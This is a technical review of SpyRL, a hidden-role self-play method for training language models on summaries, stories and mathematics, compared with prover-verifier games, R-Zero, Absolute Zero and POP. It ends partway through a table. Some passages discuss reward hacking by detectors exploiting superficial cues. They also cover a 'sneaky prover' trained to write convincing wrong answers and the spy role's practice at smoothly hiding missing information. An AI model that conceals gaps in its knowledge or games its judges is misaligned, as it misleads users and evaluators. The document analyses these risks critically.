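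2. The model does the original task under conditions that depend on the hidden fact.
3. The program asks a question about the fact that players must answer from the outputs.
4. It compares the answers with its record and computes the rewards.

The rewards are "self-verifiable" because the game itself supplies the correct answers. The idea comes from *self-supervised learning*, in which a program makes training labels out of the data. The language model BERT, for example, learned by restoring words that a program had hidden in ordinary sentences. Nobody had to label anything, because the original words were the answers. Filling in blanks has little practical use, but what BERT learned from it was useful for other tasks.

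The comparison with BERT is limited, because BERT both gave the answers and received the training signal from them. In SpyRL, the voters answer the question about the hidden fact, but the developers mainly want to improve the writers.

An earlier paper, *The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021), applied the recipe directly to the writer. A program blanked out 15 keywords in a news article, and a second model filled them in with the help of a summary. The summary's coverage score was the share of blanks filled correctly minus the share filled correctly without a summary. The model filled 33% of the blanks without a summary and 73% with human-written summaries averaging 46 words, so those summaries scored about 0.39.

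A program can check this score word by word, but it measures only one aspect of a summary. Laban and colleagues note that a model trained on coverage alone is not rewarded for writing good English. They added a fluency score from a language model and penalties for repeated phrases, unfinished sentences and stock sentence patterns. They also froze both scoring models, because models that learn together might "coordinate and cheat". In SpyRL, the voters' answers could depend on many more aspects of the writing, but the writer's reward then depends on the opinions of voters that are also in training.

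### The votes and the rewards

In the summarisation game, the civilians read a long government report, and the spy reads the same report with one continuous block masked, making up 20% of the text. In the story game, the input is a writing prompt, again with 20% masked for the spy. In the mathematics game, the players write and solve a problem based on a web document, and the program masks 40% for the spy because mathematical text is more repetitive, which makes small gaps easier to fill.

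A player voting as a *detector* gets a reward of 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise. GRPO then calculates each detector's advantage by comparing its reward with those of all five detectors. If three are right, each correct vote gets an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong vote −1.22.

There is independent evidence that models can learn from rewards for identifying hidden roles. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, first rewarded models only for winning games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which some players have secret roles. Training was erratic, and in Werewolf the average reward fell from a peak of about 0.88 to about 0.38 by the end. When they instead rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for identifying the hidden roles from a transcript, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46%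 to 65% in Werewolf. SpyRL also rewards its detectors for one specific inference, rather than for a win or loss that depends on everything that happened in the game.

The writers' reward depends on how many votes each player receives. Let m_s be the number of votes for the spy, m_j the number for civilian j, and m̄ the average number per civilian. With four civilians, the rewards are

spy: −β(m_s − m̄)

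civilian j: (β/4)(m_s − m̄) − λ(m_j − m̄)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the contest between the spy and the civilians, and λ sets the strength of the contest among the civilians. Suppose both are 1, and the spy gets three votes, one civilian gets two and the other three get none. The civilians' average is 0.5, so the spy's reward is −2.5. Each civilian gets a quarter of 2.5, or 0.625, for the spy's exposure. The accused civilian then loses 1.5 for being more suspect than average and ends up with −0.875. The other three gain 0.5 and end up with 1.125 each. The five rewards add up to zero, as they do for any set of votes:

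| Votes for the spy | Votes for the civilians | Spy's reward | Civilians' rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −5 | 1.25 each |
| 3 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | −2.5 | −0.875 and three times 1.125 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 each |
| 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.25 | −4.06 and three times 0.94 |

Like a group win rate, this reward is purely relative, so its average can't show developers whether the writing is getting better.

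### Separate baselines for the two roles

The spy usually does worse than the civilians because it has less information. If training used the raw rewards, it would discourage most of what the model writes as the spy, however well it coped with the missing text. SpyRL therefore keeps a running average of past rewards for each role and subtracts it:

b ← αb + (1 − α)r

advantage = r − b

Here b is the role's baseline, r is the new reward (for the civilian baseline, the average over the four civilians), and α controls how slowly the baseline changes.

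If the spy's reward has averaged −2.5, the civilians' baseline is 0.625, because the rewards sum to zero. With the votes from the worked example, the spy's advantage is 0, the accused civilian's is −1.5 and each other civilian's is +0.5. If the spy gets only two votes in the next game, its reward is −1.25 and its advantage is +1.25. Training then reinforces the spy's output, even though it drew more suspicion than the average civilian's.

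### Taking turns to train

The writers' rewards are only as good as the detectors' votes, and the detectors need outputs that are worth telling apart. Wang and colleagues therefore train one role at a time. They describe the schedule in two ways. In their main account, training strictly alternates between the two roles. In their appendix, the switch depends on smoothed averages of how the detectors are doing:

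- Training moves from detectors to writers when at least 90% of votes are correct and at most 10% are abstentions.
- It moves back when at least 40% of votes fail to name the spy, or at least half are abstentions.
- Each phase lasts at least five updates.

Between these limits, training stays with the current role, which keeps it from switching back and forth. The published launch command, however, sets a cycle length of one, which seems closer to strict alternation.

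The notation also treats the writer and the detector as two policies, but the launch command loads a single model to train. If the roles share weights, every update to the writer also changes the detector, even in phases meant to hold the detector fixed.

### Which part can a program check?

A program can check the spy's identity, and therefore every detector's reward. Once the votes are in, it can also compute each writer's reward exactly, but it has no record of whether a civilian deserved the votes against it. In the comments on their algorithm, Wang and colleagues call the detectors' rewards verifiable and the writers' rewards "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors". They also describe the vote as an inference about whose output is the worst.

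A detector is a language model that reads several outputs and picks one, which is what an AI judge does. The Hugging Face model card for one trained version, *SpyRL Qwen3 8B Math*, describes the method less carefully, stating that training used no reward model or AI judge and that avoiding suspicion requires "genuinely better output".

The known answer still makes this judge better than one that only has to be consistent. Suppose a detector always accuses the summary with the fewest bullet points. SERL would reward that consistency, but in SpyRL the detector would name the spy only 20% of the time if the damaged input doesn't affect the number of bullet points. Detectors that look for missing content earn more reward, so training should weaken preferences unrelated to missing information.

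Training keeps any preference that helps detectors find the spy, even a superficial one. A spy that has read only four fifths of a report may have less to say and write a shorter summary. Detectors then learn to associate short summaries with the spy, and writers learn to write more. Once the spy also writes more, length is no longer a clue, but the game doesn't reward going back to shorter summaries. Wang and colleagues chose masking that would preserve the input's style and length, to stop detectors from using such shortcuts, though the outputs may still differ in length.

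Another problem is that the game distinguishes between civilians, who all saw the full input, only when detectors wrongly vote for one of them. In the worked example, the difference between −0.875 and 1.125 comes entirely from two false accusations, for which the detectors received no reward. Better detectors make fewer of these mistakes, and with perfect detectors, the spy gets all five votes in every game and the civilians all get the same reward. The baselines then settle at −5 and 1.25, every advantage is zero, and the writers stop learning.

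The writers need detectors that make mistakes, mainly on the weaker outputs. The appendix's rule starts training the writers at 90% detector accuracy, when there is on average at most one false accusation in every two games. It returns to training the detectors at 60%, when there are up to two per game. Nothing in the detectors' reward directs false accusations toward poor summaries, but they may fall there anyway if the signs that reveal a spy also appear in civilians' careless work. Wang and colleagues do report that GPT-4o tended to give worse quality rankings to outputs with more votes.

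### Quality criteria in the prompts

The published prompts for the story game provide another route by which votes could track quality. The detection prompt shows the complete writing prompt and lists five signs of a spy:

- a story that doesn't match the prompt
- shallowness
- weak narrative craft
- low creativity
- drifting from what the other players wrote

Three of these signs are ordinary criteria for judging fiction, so a detector that follows them is applying a short rubric, whether or not they help it find the spy. The criteria initially come from the people who wrote the prompt, but training on the spy's identity can change how much weight the detector gives them.

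The writers' instructions strengthen the connection between being the spy and writing badly. Civilians are told to include subtext, a turning point and fresh imagery, while the spy is told that its story "can be slightly more general". The detection prompt then lists a generic style as a reason for suspicion. A detector could therefore find the spy partly because the two roles had different instructions. If so, its success is weaker evidence that missing information makes writing worse.

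The detection prompt also gives every voter the same material, although the paper's formula lets each player judge from its own input. Wang and colleagues argue that collective voting makes the signal less vulnerable to bias, but all five votes are sampled from one judge given the same prompt.

Voters in SpyRL can abstain by answering "N/A", but an abstention earns the same 0 as a wrong vote, so guessing is always at least as good. *Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), SpyRL's forerunner for images, instead gave 1 for a correct vote, −0.5 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong vote. Under that rule, a player does better on average by abstaining when its best guess has less than a 25% chance of being right.

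### Earlier language games

Other games used for training avoid unverified votes by letting a rule decide the winner. In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to make a defender say it unknowingly, while the defender tries to guess it. A program can check the result by searching the conversation for the word. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, trained LLaMA-2-7B to imitate GPT-4's games and then to play against itself. Its average score on eight benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, rose from 49.2 to 52.6. A version with more supervised training instead of self-play reached 51.2. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. A 4-billion-parameter model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, compared with 39.7% for imitating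 a stronger model's games. SpyRL takes its separate baselines from *SPIRAL*. Without them, SPIRAL's models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 steps.

Word games and poker provide checkable rewards, but they aren't the tasks developers care about, so any benefit has to carry over to other work. SpyRL's players practise the target task itself, so the doubt is instead whether the reward measures how well they do it.

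*Prover-verifier games* train a model on the target task itself and use problems with known answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. The helpful prover had to write correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier, and the sneaky prover had to write incorrect solutions that also convinced it. The verifier used the known answers to learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. As training progressed, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately.

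This resembles SpyRL in that one model plays honest and deceptive roles against a judge that improves. But the provers' reward includes a correctness check, which SpyRL's writers don't have, and a solution that fits its role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, however convincing the second is. Even with this check, the helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained on correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids the tax by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check.

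*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had also already trained models on a hidden-role game, Among Us, in which crew members try to identify impostors. Players move around a map and can base their accusations on what they saw there, whereas in a game like Mafia nobody can disprove what a player says. A source document can provide similar evidence for judging SpyRL's summaries, because a detector with the full report can identify the spy's wrong guesses.

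### What a player has to show

To avoid votes, a player must convince the others that it saw the whole input. When the task is summarization, this is close to rewarding completeness. Suppose a report on a water programme has five chapters and the spy's copy lacks the fourth, on rising costs. A civilian that mentions the cost figures shows that it had the chapter. If the spy invents a figure, a detector with the full text may catch it, so the game also gives some reward for accuracy.

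Readers want more than completeness, however. A civilian that skips a seemingly minor fourth chapter to explain the main finding properly could write the best of the five summaries and still look like the spy. The safest strategy is to include a recognisable detail from every part of the report. At the extreme, a summary could end with a list of one figure from each chapter, which would clear its writer of suspicion but help few readers. The detectors' other criteria and SpyRL's small KL penalty may prevent this, but they still leave a milder preference for covering everything over selecting what matters.

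The connection between quality and the game's result is weaker for stories. Masking 20% of a 30-word writing prompt hides only six words from the spy. If those words contain the central idea, a civilian can prove that it saw them by using the idea, which takes no special skill. If they are unimportant, the spy can write as good a story as anyone else, and the detectors have nothing to identify it by. Better characters or prose can protect a player only if the detectors assume that spies write badly, as the detection prompt instructs them to.

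In the published prompts, the spy gets no writing prompt, instead of one with 20% masked, and players read the earlier stories before writing their own. This resembles *Vision-Zero*, where the spy saw a blank image and the players gave clues in turn. It isn't clear how these prompts relate to the paper's main account, but they change the incentives. A spy that writes first can only guess the topic, so detectors can often catch it without judging the writing, while a spy that writes later can borrow the topic from the civilians. A civilian that makes the theme obvious therefore proves its own innocence but also helps the spy hide. Balancing these two effects was part of the game in *Vision-Zero*, but here it could give civilians a reason to write less clearly.

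Detectors also look for stories that drift from the others, which may discourage originality. If four players turn a prompt about a lighthouse into a ghost story and one writes a comedy about its repair bill, the comedy looks like the work of a player who missed something. Peer prediction has a similar weakness in fiction.

Playing the spy also gives the model practice in hiding what it doesn't know. The spy's advantage is highest when it fills a gap so smoothly that the other players don't notice, which could be a problem if the same model later summarises a document with a page missing. Cheng and colleagues similarly warned that their models might have learned to cheat or bluff to win Adversarial Taboo. In SpyRL, detectors with the full text can penalise invented facts in a summary. The same skill may be harmless or even useful in a story, where almost everything is invented.

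## What did the hidden-role game improve, and was the game the cause?

Wang and colleagues used SpyRL to train Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with separate runs for summaries, stories and mathematics. Both models got better at all three. AI judges preferred the trained models' writing to the untrained models' in about three out of four comparisons, and people who read the smaller model's stories mostly agreed. Whether the game caused the better writing is much less certain, because nearly all the experiments that removed parts of the game measured mathematical performance.

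Most of the writing results are win rates from GPT-4o, which judged each pair of outputs in both orders. A model won a pair if GPT-4o preferred it both times, or preferred it once and called a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. The published rules don't include how ties enter the win rate, but the untrained models scored between 50% and 53% against themselves. That would hardly be possible if ties counted as losses, so they probably count as half a win or drop out. Which of these applies affects what a win rate means. For example, if 40% of pairs were ties and dropped out, a win rate of 75% would mean that the trained model won 45% of all pairs and lost 15%.

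### Summaries

The other measure for summaries is *ROUGE-L*, a version of the word-overlap score from the 2020 summarisation study. A program finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the summary and in a human-written reference, with other words allowed in between. It divides the length of this series by the length of the summary to get the precision P, and by the length of the reference to get the recall R. The usual score combines the two:

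ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "the water programme cost more than planned" and the summary is "the programme cost far more than expected". Both contain the words "the programme cost more than" in that order. That is five of the seven words in each, so the score is 0.71, or 71 out of 100. The summary "Spending went over budget" would score zero, although it means the same as the reference.

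The table shows the ROUGE-L scores before and after training and GPT-4o's win rates for the trained models over the untrained ones:

| Benchmark | ROUGE-L, 4B | Win rate, 4B | ROUGE-L, 8B | Win rate, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | 30.2 → 36.7 | 74.6% | 29.0 → 34.1 | 78.2% |
| Multi-News | 23.1 → 26.4 | 80.2% | 23.1 → 25.8 | 68.5% |
| QMSum | 21.3 → 25.3 | 68.4% | 19.2 → 23.2 | 78.2% |
| VCSum | 15.1 → 19.1 | 70.2% | 14.9 → 19.1 | 72.5% |
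| SAMSum | 43.2 → 48.2 | 76.2% | 44.3 → 48.5 | 79.5% |
| Average win rate | | 73.9% | | 75.4% |

When Gemini-3.5-Flash replaced GPT-4o as the judge, the average win rates were 79.8% and 76.1%.

The 4B summariser was trained only on GovReport, a collection of long government reports, according to its SpyRL model card. Its gains on the other four benchmarks, which include news articles, meetings and chat conversations, therefore transferred from training on government reports. A second 4B model, trained on medical papers from PubMed, improved by an average of 4.9 ROUGE-L points across medical papers, other scientific papers and legislative bills. It won 70.2% of comparisons with the untrained model.

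ROUGE-L is useful here because training used neither the reference summaries nor GPT-4o's judgments. It also helps check whether the gains came only from longer summaries. GovReport's references run to several hundred words, so a model that used to write too little could raise its score by writing more. SAMSum's references are usually a sentence or two, so writing more can lower the score. For example, a 20-word summary that shares ten words in order with a 20-word reference scores 50, but a 40-word summary with the same ten matches scores 33. The trained models improved on both benchmarks, so they can't just have learned to write longer summaries everywhere.

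Even so, the score doesn't directly measure how well a reader would understand the report. In 2020, ROUGE matched people's preferences no better than chance once a model had been trained on human feedback. Wang and colleagues report no human evaluation of the summaries and no check for invented facts. Such a check would have been particularly useful because the spy practises hiding the fact that it hasn't read everything.

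SpyRL's summaries also beat those of R-Zero and Absolute Zero, two methods in which a model sets and solves its own problems, on every benchmark. These comparisons are less demanding than they look, because Wang and colleagues describe their version of Absolute Zero as trained on mathematics, apparently with no training in summarising. Even so, it raised the 4B model's GovReport score from 30.2 to 33.2, nearly half of SpyRL's gain, and its summaries won 61.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's across the five benchmarks.

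### Stories and their readers

For stories, the trained models' overall win rates against the untrained ones were:

| Model | Prompts from | GPT-4o | Gemini-3.5-Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | WritingPrompts | 81.3% | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| 4B | WritingBench | 75.1% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 8B | WritingPrompts | 76.5% | 77.8% | Not tested |
| 8B | WritingBench | 78.1% | 77.0% | Not tested |

The human test is the best evidence that the stories improved. Ten PhD students ranked four anonymous responses to each of 400 prompts, half from each benchmark. The responses came from the untrained 4B model and three trained models, R-Zero, Absolute Zero and SpyRL. On WritingPrompts, SpyRL's story ranked above the untrained model's 82.5% of the time for emotion and 80.0% for novelty, but only 64.5% for consistency. SpyRL's overall win rates against R-Zero and Absolute Zero were between 72.0% and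 80.5%.

Each student judged 40 prompts, and each prompt had only one reader, so nobody can calculate how often two readers would have agreed, as Motwani and colleagues could with their three annotators. But any one reader with unusual taste would have supplied only a tenth of the verdicts. Suppose each student judged 20 prompts from WritingPrompts, and two of them chose SpyRL's story every time. Leaving those two out would lower the win rate only from 80% to 75%, so a couple of odd readers can't explain the result. Chance can't explain it either, because a win rate of 80% over 200 prompts has a standard error of about three points.

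Wang and colleagues also used the students' verdicts to check GPT-4o. When GPT-4o preferred SpyRL's story overall, the student agreed 91.0% of the time, and GPT-4o picked out 93.8% of the cases in which the student preferred SpyRL. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the students preferred SpyRL's story to the untrained model's in 82.5% of cases. A judge that always chose SpyRL would therefore score 82.5% on the first measure and 100% on the second. If the published figures come from those same comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with the student in only about 56% of the cases where the student preferred the untrained model's story. GPT-4o is a decent guide to which model people prefer on average, but it is poor at detecting when training made a story worse.

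### Against a rubric and a larger judge

A gain over the untrained model doesn't show that a hidden-role game was needed to get it. The most relevant comparison is with Rubrics as Rewards, which trains on a judge's rubric scores. Wang and colleagues trained one such model with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge and another with GPT-4o. SpyRL's overall win rates were:

| Judge that trained the opponent | WritingPrompts | WritingBench | Cost of the judge |
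|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.3% | 56.2% | about $200 |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.2% | about $900 |

SpyRL did somewhat better than training on a 27-billion-parameter judge's scores and about as well as training on GPT-4o's. Against the GPT-4o-trained model, it was slightly ahead on novelty and emotion but behind on coherence and consistency, where its win rates were between 43.7% and 45.8%. GPT-4o apparently judged this comparison too, which may have helped the model trained on its scores.

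The training budgets may not have matched. The rubric-trained models had 50 iterations and SpyRL had 100. If SpyRL's training strictly alternated between roles, about 50 of its iterations trained the writer, so both methods had about the same number of writing updates. But the published launch command trains a single model for both roles, in which case the other 50 iterations also changed the writer and SpyRL had twice as much training. If training followed the accuracy-based schedule in the appendix, the split between roles could be different.

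The dollar figures also leave out the computation used for voting. SpyRL uses no paid outside judge, but it has to generate its own votes. The detection prompt for stories allows up to 2,000 tokens per vote, and a story has 300 to 500 words, so voting may take more computation than writing.

*EvoRS* (2026), which trains models for writing and roleplay, is better designed to answer this kind of question. It compares its own reward method with four others, using the same data, number of rollouts and GRPO pipeline. One 27-billion-parameter model computes all the rewards, and several other models judge the results. It doesn't test SpyRL.

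Even with equal budgets, beating rubric scores wouldn't show that the spy matters. SpyRL's detectors compare outputs, while the rubric judges apparently score them. In Motwani and colleagues' experiments, which had no game, replacing scores with comparisons accounted for most of the improvement in fiction. SpyRL's lead over the Qwen3.5-trained model could also come from using comparisons.

### Do votes follow quality?

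Wang and colleagues tested the link between votes and quality by running 100 games with stories and 100 with reports. GPT-4o ranked the five outputs in each game from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the team averaged the ranks of outputs that had received the same number of votes:

| Votes received | Stories, average rank | Reports, average rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.53 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 3.14 | 3.38 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 3.75 |
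| 4 | 3.83 | 4.30 |
| 6 | 3.88 | 4.75 |
| 8 | 4.80 | 5.00 |

(Five players would cast only five votes. The launch command samples eight responses per prompt, which may be where eight votes come from.)

The trend is clear, but the averages are hard to interpret because they combine spies with civilians. Suppose the detectors always caught the spy and GPT-4o always ranked the spy's output last, but the votes contained no information about which civilian wrote best. The four civilians would get no votes and share ranks 1 to 4, for an average of 2.5, while the spy would get every vote and rank 5. Those averages almost exactly match the published values for zero and eight votes.

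The values in between are ambiguous. Stories with one vote have an average rank of 3.14, which could mean that wrongly accused civilians write worse stories than the others. The average would also be 3.14 if the accused civilians were no worse than average and about a quarter of these stories were by spies who had nearly escaped detection and whom GPT-4o ranked last. Averages for civilians alone would distinguish the two explanations. They would also be more relevant to training, because the reward is supposed to teach a civilian to write better than others who saw the same input.

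Votes and rankings should also agree to some extent because the detection prompt for stories includes ordinary quality criteria and GPT-4o was ranking the stories by quality. That would be true even if no player were hiding anything.

### Taking the game apart, mostly in mathematics

The clearest evidence that the game matters comes from training the 4B model on mathematics with parts of the method missing. These are its scores on Math500, a set of 500 problems, after 100 epochs:

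| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| Detectors only | 69.2% |
| Everyone sees the full input, so there is no spy | 71.6% |
| Writers only, with the detectors frozen | 72.3% |
| Full game | 79.5% |

The full game had already reached 78.2% by epoch 40, when the versions without a spy or without detector training were at 71% to 72%. That gap is larger than sampling error would normally produce on 500 problems. It also fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that detectors have to improve along with the writers. Without a spy, the detectors have no correct answer to learn from, and the score is about the same as when they are frozen.

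In two other experiments, changing one part of the method left the model worse than before training. Updating the writer and the detector in the same epoch, instead of alternating between them, reduced accuracy on Math500 to 53.1%, far below the untrained model's. Training without separate baselines for spies and civilians lowered the average over seven benchmarks from 41.4% to 37.5%, whereas the complete method raised it to 50.4%. Ou and colleagues trained a writer and a judge together in SERL and got better writing, so simultaneous updates may not be harmful for every method or task.

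Increasing the number of players from three to five raised the average gain on five reasoning benchmarks from 5.5 to 9.3 points, but adding players beyond five made little difference.

Mathematics is a good subject for such experiments because the benchmarks have known answers and a pleasant style doesn't raise the score. The gains were broad. The 8B model's average over the seven benchmarks rose by 6.16 points, and the 4B model also improved on three harder tests. Some of the individual gains amount to only a few more correct answers. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the 4B model's rise from 6.7% to 20.0% means it solved six instead of two.

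Even here, part of the improvement may be in presentation. The untrained 4B model scored 26.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. A model can score that low because it runs out of tokens or puts its answer outside the place the marking program checks, and training can fix both without teaching any science. The detectors practise putting their votes in the same kind of box that mathematics benchmarks use for answers. But training only the detectors added just one point on Math500, so this habit alone can't explain the gain there.

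The larger problem is that results in mathematics may not explain results in fiction. In mathematics, a better detector can find wrong steps, which are faults whatever the reader's taste, but a model that gets better at spotting the spy's story may only have learned to notice when a story misses the theme. Mathematics scores can also rise after training on an unrelated task. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base only on a simple form of poker and improved its mathematics by 8.6%, which is not evidence that poker improves short stories.

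### How much has to be hidden?

Wang and colleagues ran one experiment of this kind on writing, training the 4B summariser with 40% of the spy's report masked instead of 20%. ROUGE-L on GovReport rose from 36.7 to 37.0, and the average win rate over the five benchmarks rose from 73.9% to 74.5%. They take this as a sign that the method needs little tuning, because the spy's separate baseline adjusts to the difficulty of its role.

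That explanation is reasonable, but there is another. If doubling the missing text makes no difference, the missing text may contribute little, and the improvement may come from detectors comparing summaries against the criteria in their prompt. A run with nothing masked would distinguish these explanations. In mathematics, such a run lost most of the gain, which supports the game as the cause, but there is no such result for summaries and stories.

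For stories, even what the spy was shown is uncertain. The printed instructions give it no writing prompt, but the paper's main account and the SpyRL model card for the 4B story writer both describe a prompt with a continuous 20% masked. If the released model was trained with the spy given no prompt, the votes would have put little pressure on the quality of the prose, except through the craft criteria. The reported gain would still be real, but the theory that missing information exposes weak writing would explain little of it.

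### What carried over between tasks

If SpyRL taught the models something general about writing, training on one kind of text should help with another. Wang and colleagues tested each trained 4B model on tasks it hadn't practised and compared it with the untrained model:

| Trained on | Tested on | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | Summaries, average of five benchmarks | 53.8% |
| Mathematics | Summaries, average of five benchmarks | 43.5% |
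| Summaries | Stories, overall | 59.1% |
| Mathematics | Stories, overall | 40.9% |

The paper describes the transfer between stories and summaries as positive in both directions, but the gain from stories to summaries is slight. Story training raised the average win rate on the summarization benchmarks by about two points, from the 51.7% that the untrained model scored against itself. The largest gain was on GovReport, where the win rate rose from 51.2% to 56.1%, and there was no gain on VCSum.

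The transfer from summaries to stories is more convincing. It was largest for coherence (64.2%) and consistency (63.1%), which a model could plausibly learn from organising a long report, and smaller for novelty (55.8%) and emotion (53.2%). The transfer also can't come from the craft instructions in the story prompts, because the summariser never received them.

Training on mathematics made both kinds of writing worse. The voting rules were the same in all three tasks, so this counts against the idea that any training with this game teaches a model to please AI judges. The difference came from what the players practised and the instructions in their prompts. Oddly, though, Absolute Zero, apparently also trained on mathematics, improved the same model's summaries.

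### Better stories or a learned style?

The story-trained model's largest gain was in novelty, at 84.3% on WritingPrompts as judged by GPT-4o. Summary training produced only a little of that gain, so something in the story training must have produced it. That could be the game or the instructions. Every civilian's prompt asked for fresh imagery and non-obvious choices, in 300 to 500 words of plain paragraphs. After 100 iterations of writing this way, a model may keep doing so even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

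*GIFT* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that the instructions contributed to SpyRL's improvement. It trains models on the ordinary version of Who's the Spy, where players describe a word and vote on whose word was different. The reward for winning wasn't enough to produce variety in that game. The model tended to repeat nearly the same description from turn to turn, so *GIFT* added a hint to the prompt asking for more varied and informative language. SpyRL's players write whole stories and have a different reward, so this is only an analogy.

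A habit of following good instructions has some value if it makes a model write with more subtext by default and readers enjoy the result. But a developer could get the same effect without any training by adding a paragraph to the prompt. Wang and colleagues don't report how the untrained model writes when it has the civilians' instructions. Of the missing tests, this is the easiest to run and probably the most informative. If the untrained model with those instructions matched the trained model, the game would have contributed little beyond making the model follow them without being prompted.

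Wang and colleagues also don't report average lengths for the stories or summaries, or a win rate with length or format held equal. The prompt's 500-word limit could have made the trained model's stories longer or shorter than the untrained model's, so the direction of any length bias is unknown. The human test doesn't rule out such a bias, because people can also prefer a story for its length. A correction as large as the one in the 2020 summarisation study, about five points, would leave SpyRL with a clear lead, but nobody has measured how large the correction for SpyRL should be.

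The evidence that substance improved, and not just style, is stronger for summaries than for stories. Two measures with different weaknesses improved on five summary benchmarks, four of which the models hadn't trained on. People's preference for the stories is good evidence of a gain, but it doesn't show whether the storytelling got better or the models learned a consistent style that readers like.

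### The runs that would isolate the game

To find out whether the spy matters for fiction, a developer could keep five players, the voting and the craft criteria, but give everyone the full prompt and have a frozen copy of the model pick the weakest story. This would be ordinary training on comparisons. Motwani and colleagues trained a model of the same size without a game, using a frozen copy of the model as the judge, and professional annotators preferred its stories to those of the starting model 70.5% of the time. Large gains in fiction therefore don't require a spy, but the prompts and readers were different, so the two results don't establish whether SpyRL's 80% is better or equivalent.

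The opposite experiment would keep the spy and remove the criteria. All players would get identical writing instructions, and the detectors would only decide who had seen the damaged prompt. If the stories still improved, hidden information could improve quality by itself. If they stopped improving, the detectors' opinions about craft would be the more likely cause of the original gains, and SpyRL would be closer to a self-judge with a rubric than its description suggests. Both experiments would need the same number of writing updates as the full game and the same prompts at test time.

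No independent replication or detailed critique of SpyRL seems to have appeared. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 repeats the published results in *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* (2026) without an outside test. The code and several trained models are public, so anyone can, without training a model, generate stories from the trained and untrained 4B models using the same instructions and compare pairs of similar length.

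## Can a model also write its own open-ended tasks and marking criteria?

SpyRL and the self-judging methods still need people to supply reports and writing prompts. *Proposer-solver self-play* generates the tasks as well. One copy of a model writes tasks and another attempts them. The task writer gets the highest reward for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the solver, so the tasks have to get harder as the solver improves. R-Zero and Absolute Zero, which Wang and colleagues compared with SpyRL, do this in mathematics and programming. Two methods from 2026, POP and SCOPE, extend it to open-ended tasks by basing the marking criteria on a document that the solver isn't given.

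### Why the first versions needed checkable answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each question ten times. The Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

1 − 2|p − ½|

where p is the share of answers that match the most common one. If five of the ten agree, the reward is 1. If eight agree, it is 0.4, and if all ten agree, it is 0. The trained Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and a filter keeps those on which three to seven answers agree. The Solver trains on these, earning 1 for each answer that matches the majority and 0 otherwise.

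The majority vote replaces the answer key, which works in mathematics because separate attempts at an equation can produce the same number. Ten stories written for one prompt will all differ, so there is no majority to match. Huang, Yu and colleagues say they chose mathematics partly because its answers are objective.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checks answers by running code. A model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The same model then tries to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or work out the program. The reward for writing a task is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds, so a task solved once in ten attempts gets 0.9. R-Zero's filter would discard a question with so little agreement, because the question may be ambiguous or the majority answer may be wrong.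 Absolute Zero can reward such hard tasks because Python has already run the program and confirmed its output.

Both methods improved mathematical performance. Absolute Zero raised the averages of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. On its own set of benchmarks, R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 42.6 to 49.1. Training the Challenger mattered. According to the *R-Zero* project page, the model reached 44.4 with questions from an untrained Challenger and 48.1 after one round with a trained one.

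A program can't confirm that a request for an essay makes sense, and voting can't settle whether the resulting essay is good.

### POP: criteria from a document

*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) introduced POP, which uses one model in every role. As the proposer, the model reads up to 1,024 words of a document and writes a request and a reference answer. As the solver, it sees only the request and writes 32 answers. The model then writes a rubric of up to five weighted criteria, using the document, the reference answer and about ten of the solver's answers. Finally, it grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. The grader doesn't see the document, but the rubric can include correct answers taken from it.

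In one of the paper's examples, which starts with an article about bacterial enzymes, the task is to suggest which enzymes could break down a modified component of RNA and how to test them. The rubric lists four enzymes from the article. Neither of the two answers that POP chose for training mentioned any of the four, but the better answer proposed a related enzyme from *E. coli* and scored 1.0 out of 2. The other named unrelated enzymes and scored 0.3.

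POP trains the solver with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each request. It drops a pair if their scores are equal or their lengths differ by more than 100 words. The proposer and the rubric writer get no reward. The starting model writes all the tasks before training begins, so their difficulty doesn't adjust to the solver's ability.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, with separate runs for health questions, creative writing and general instructions:

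| Benchmark | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
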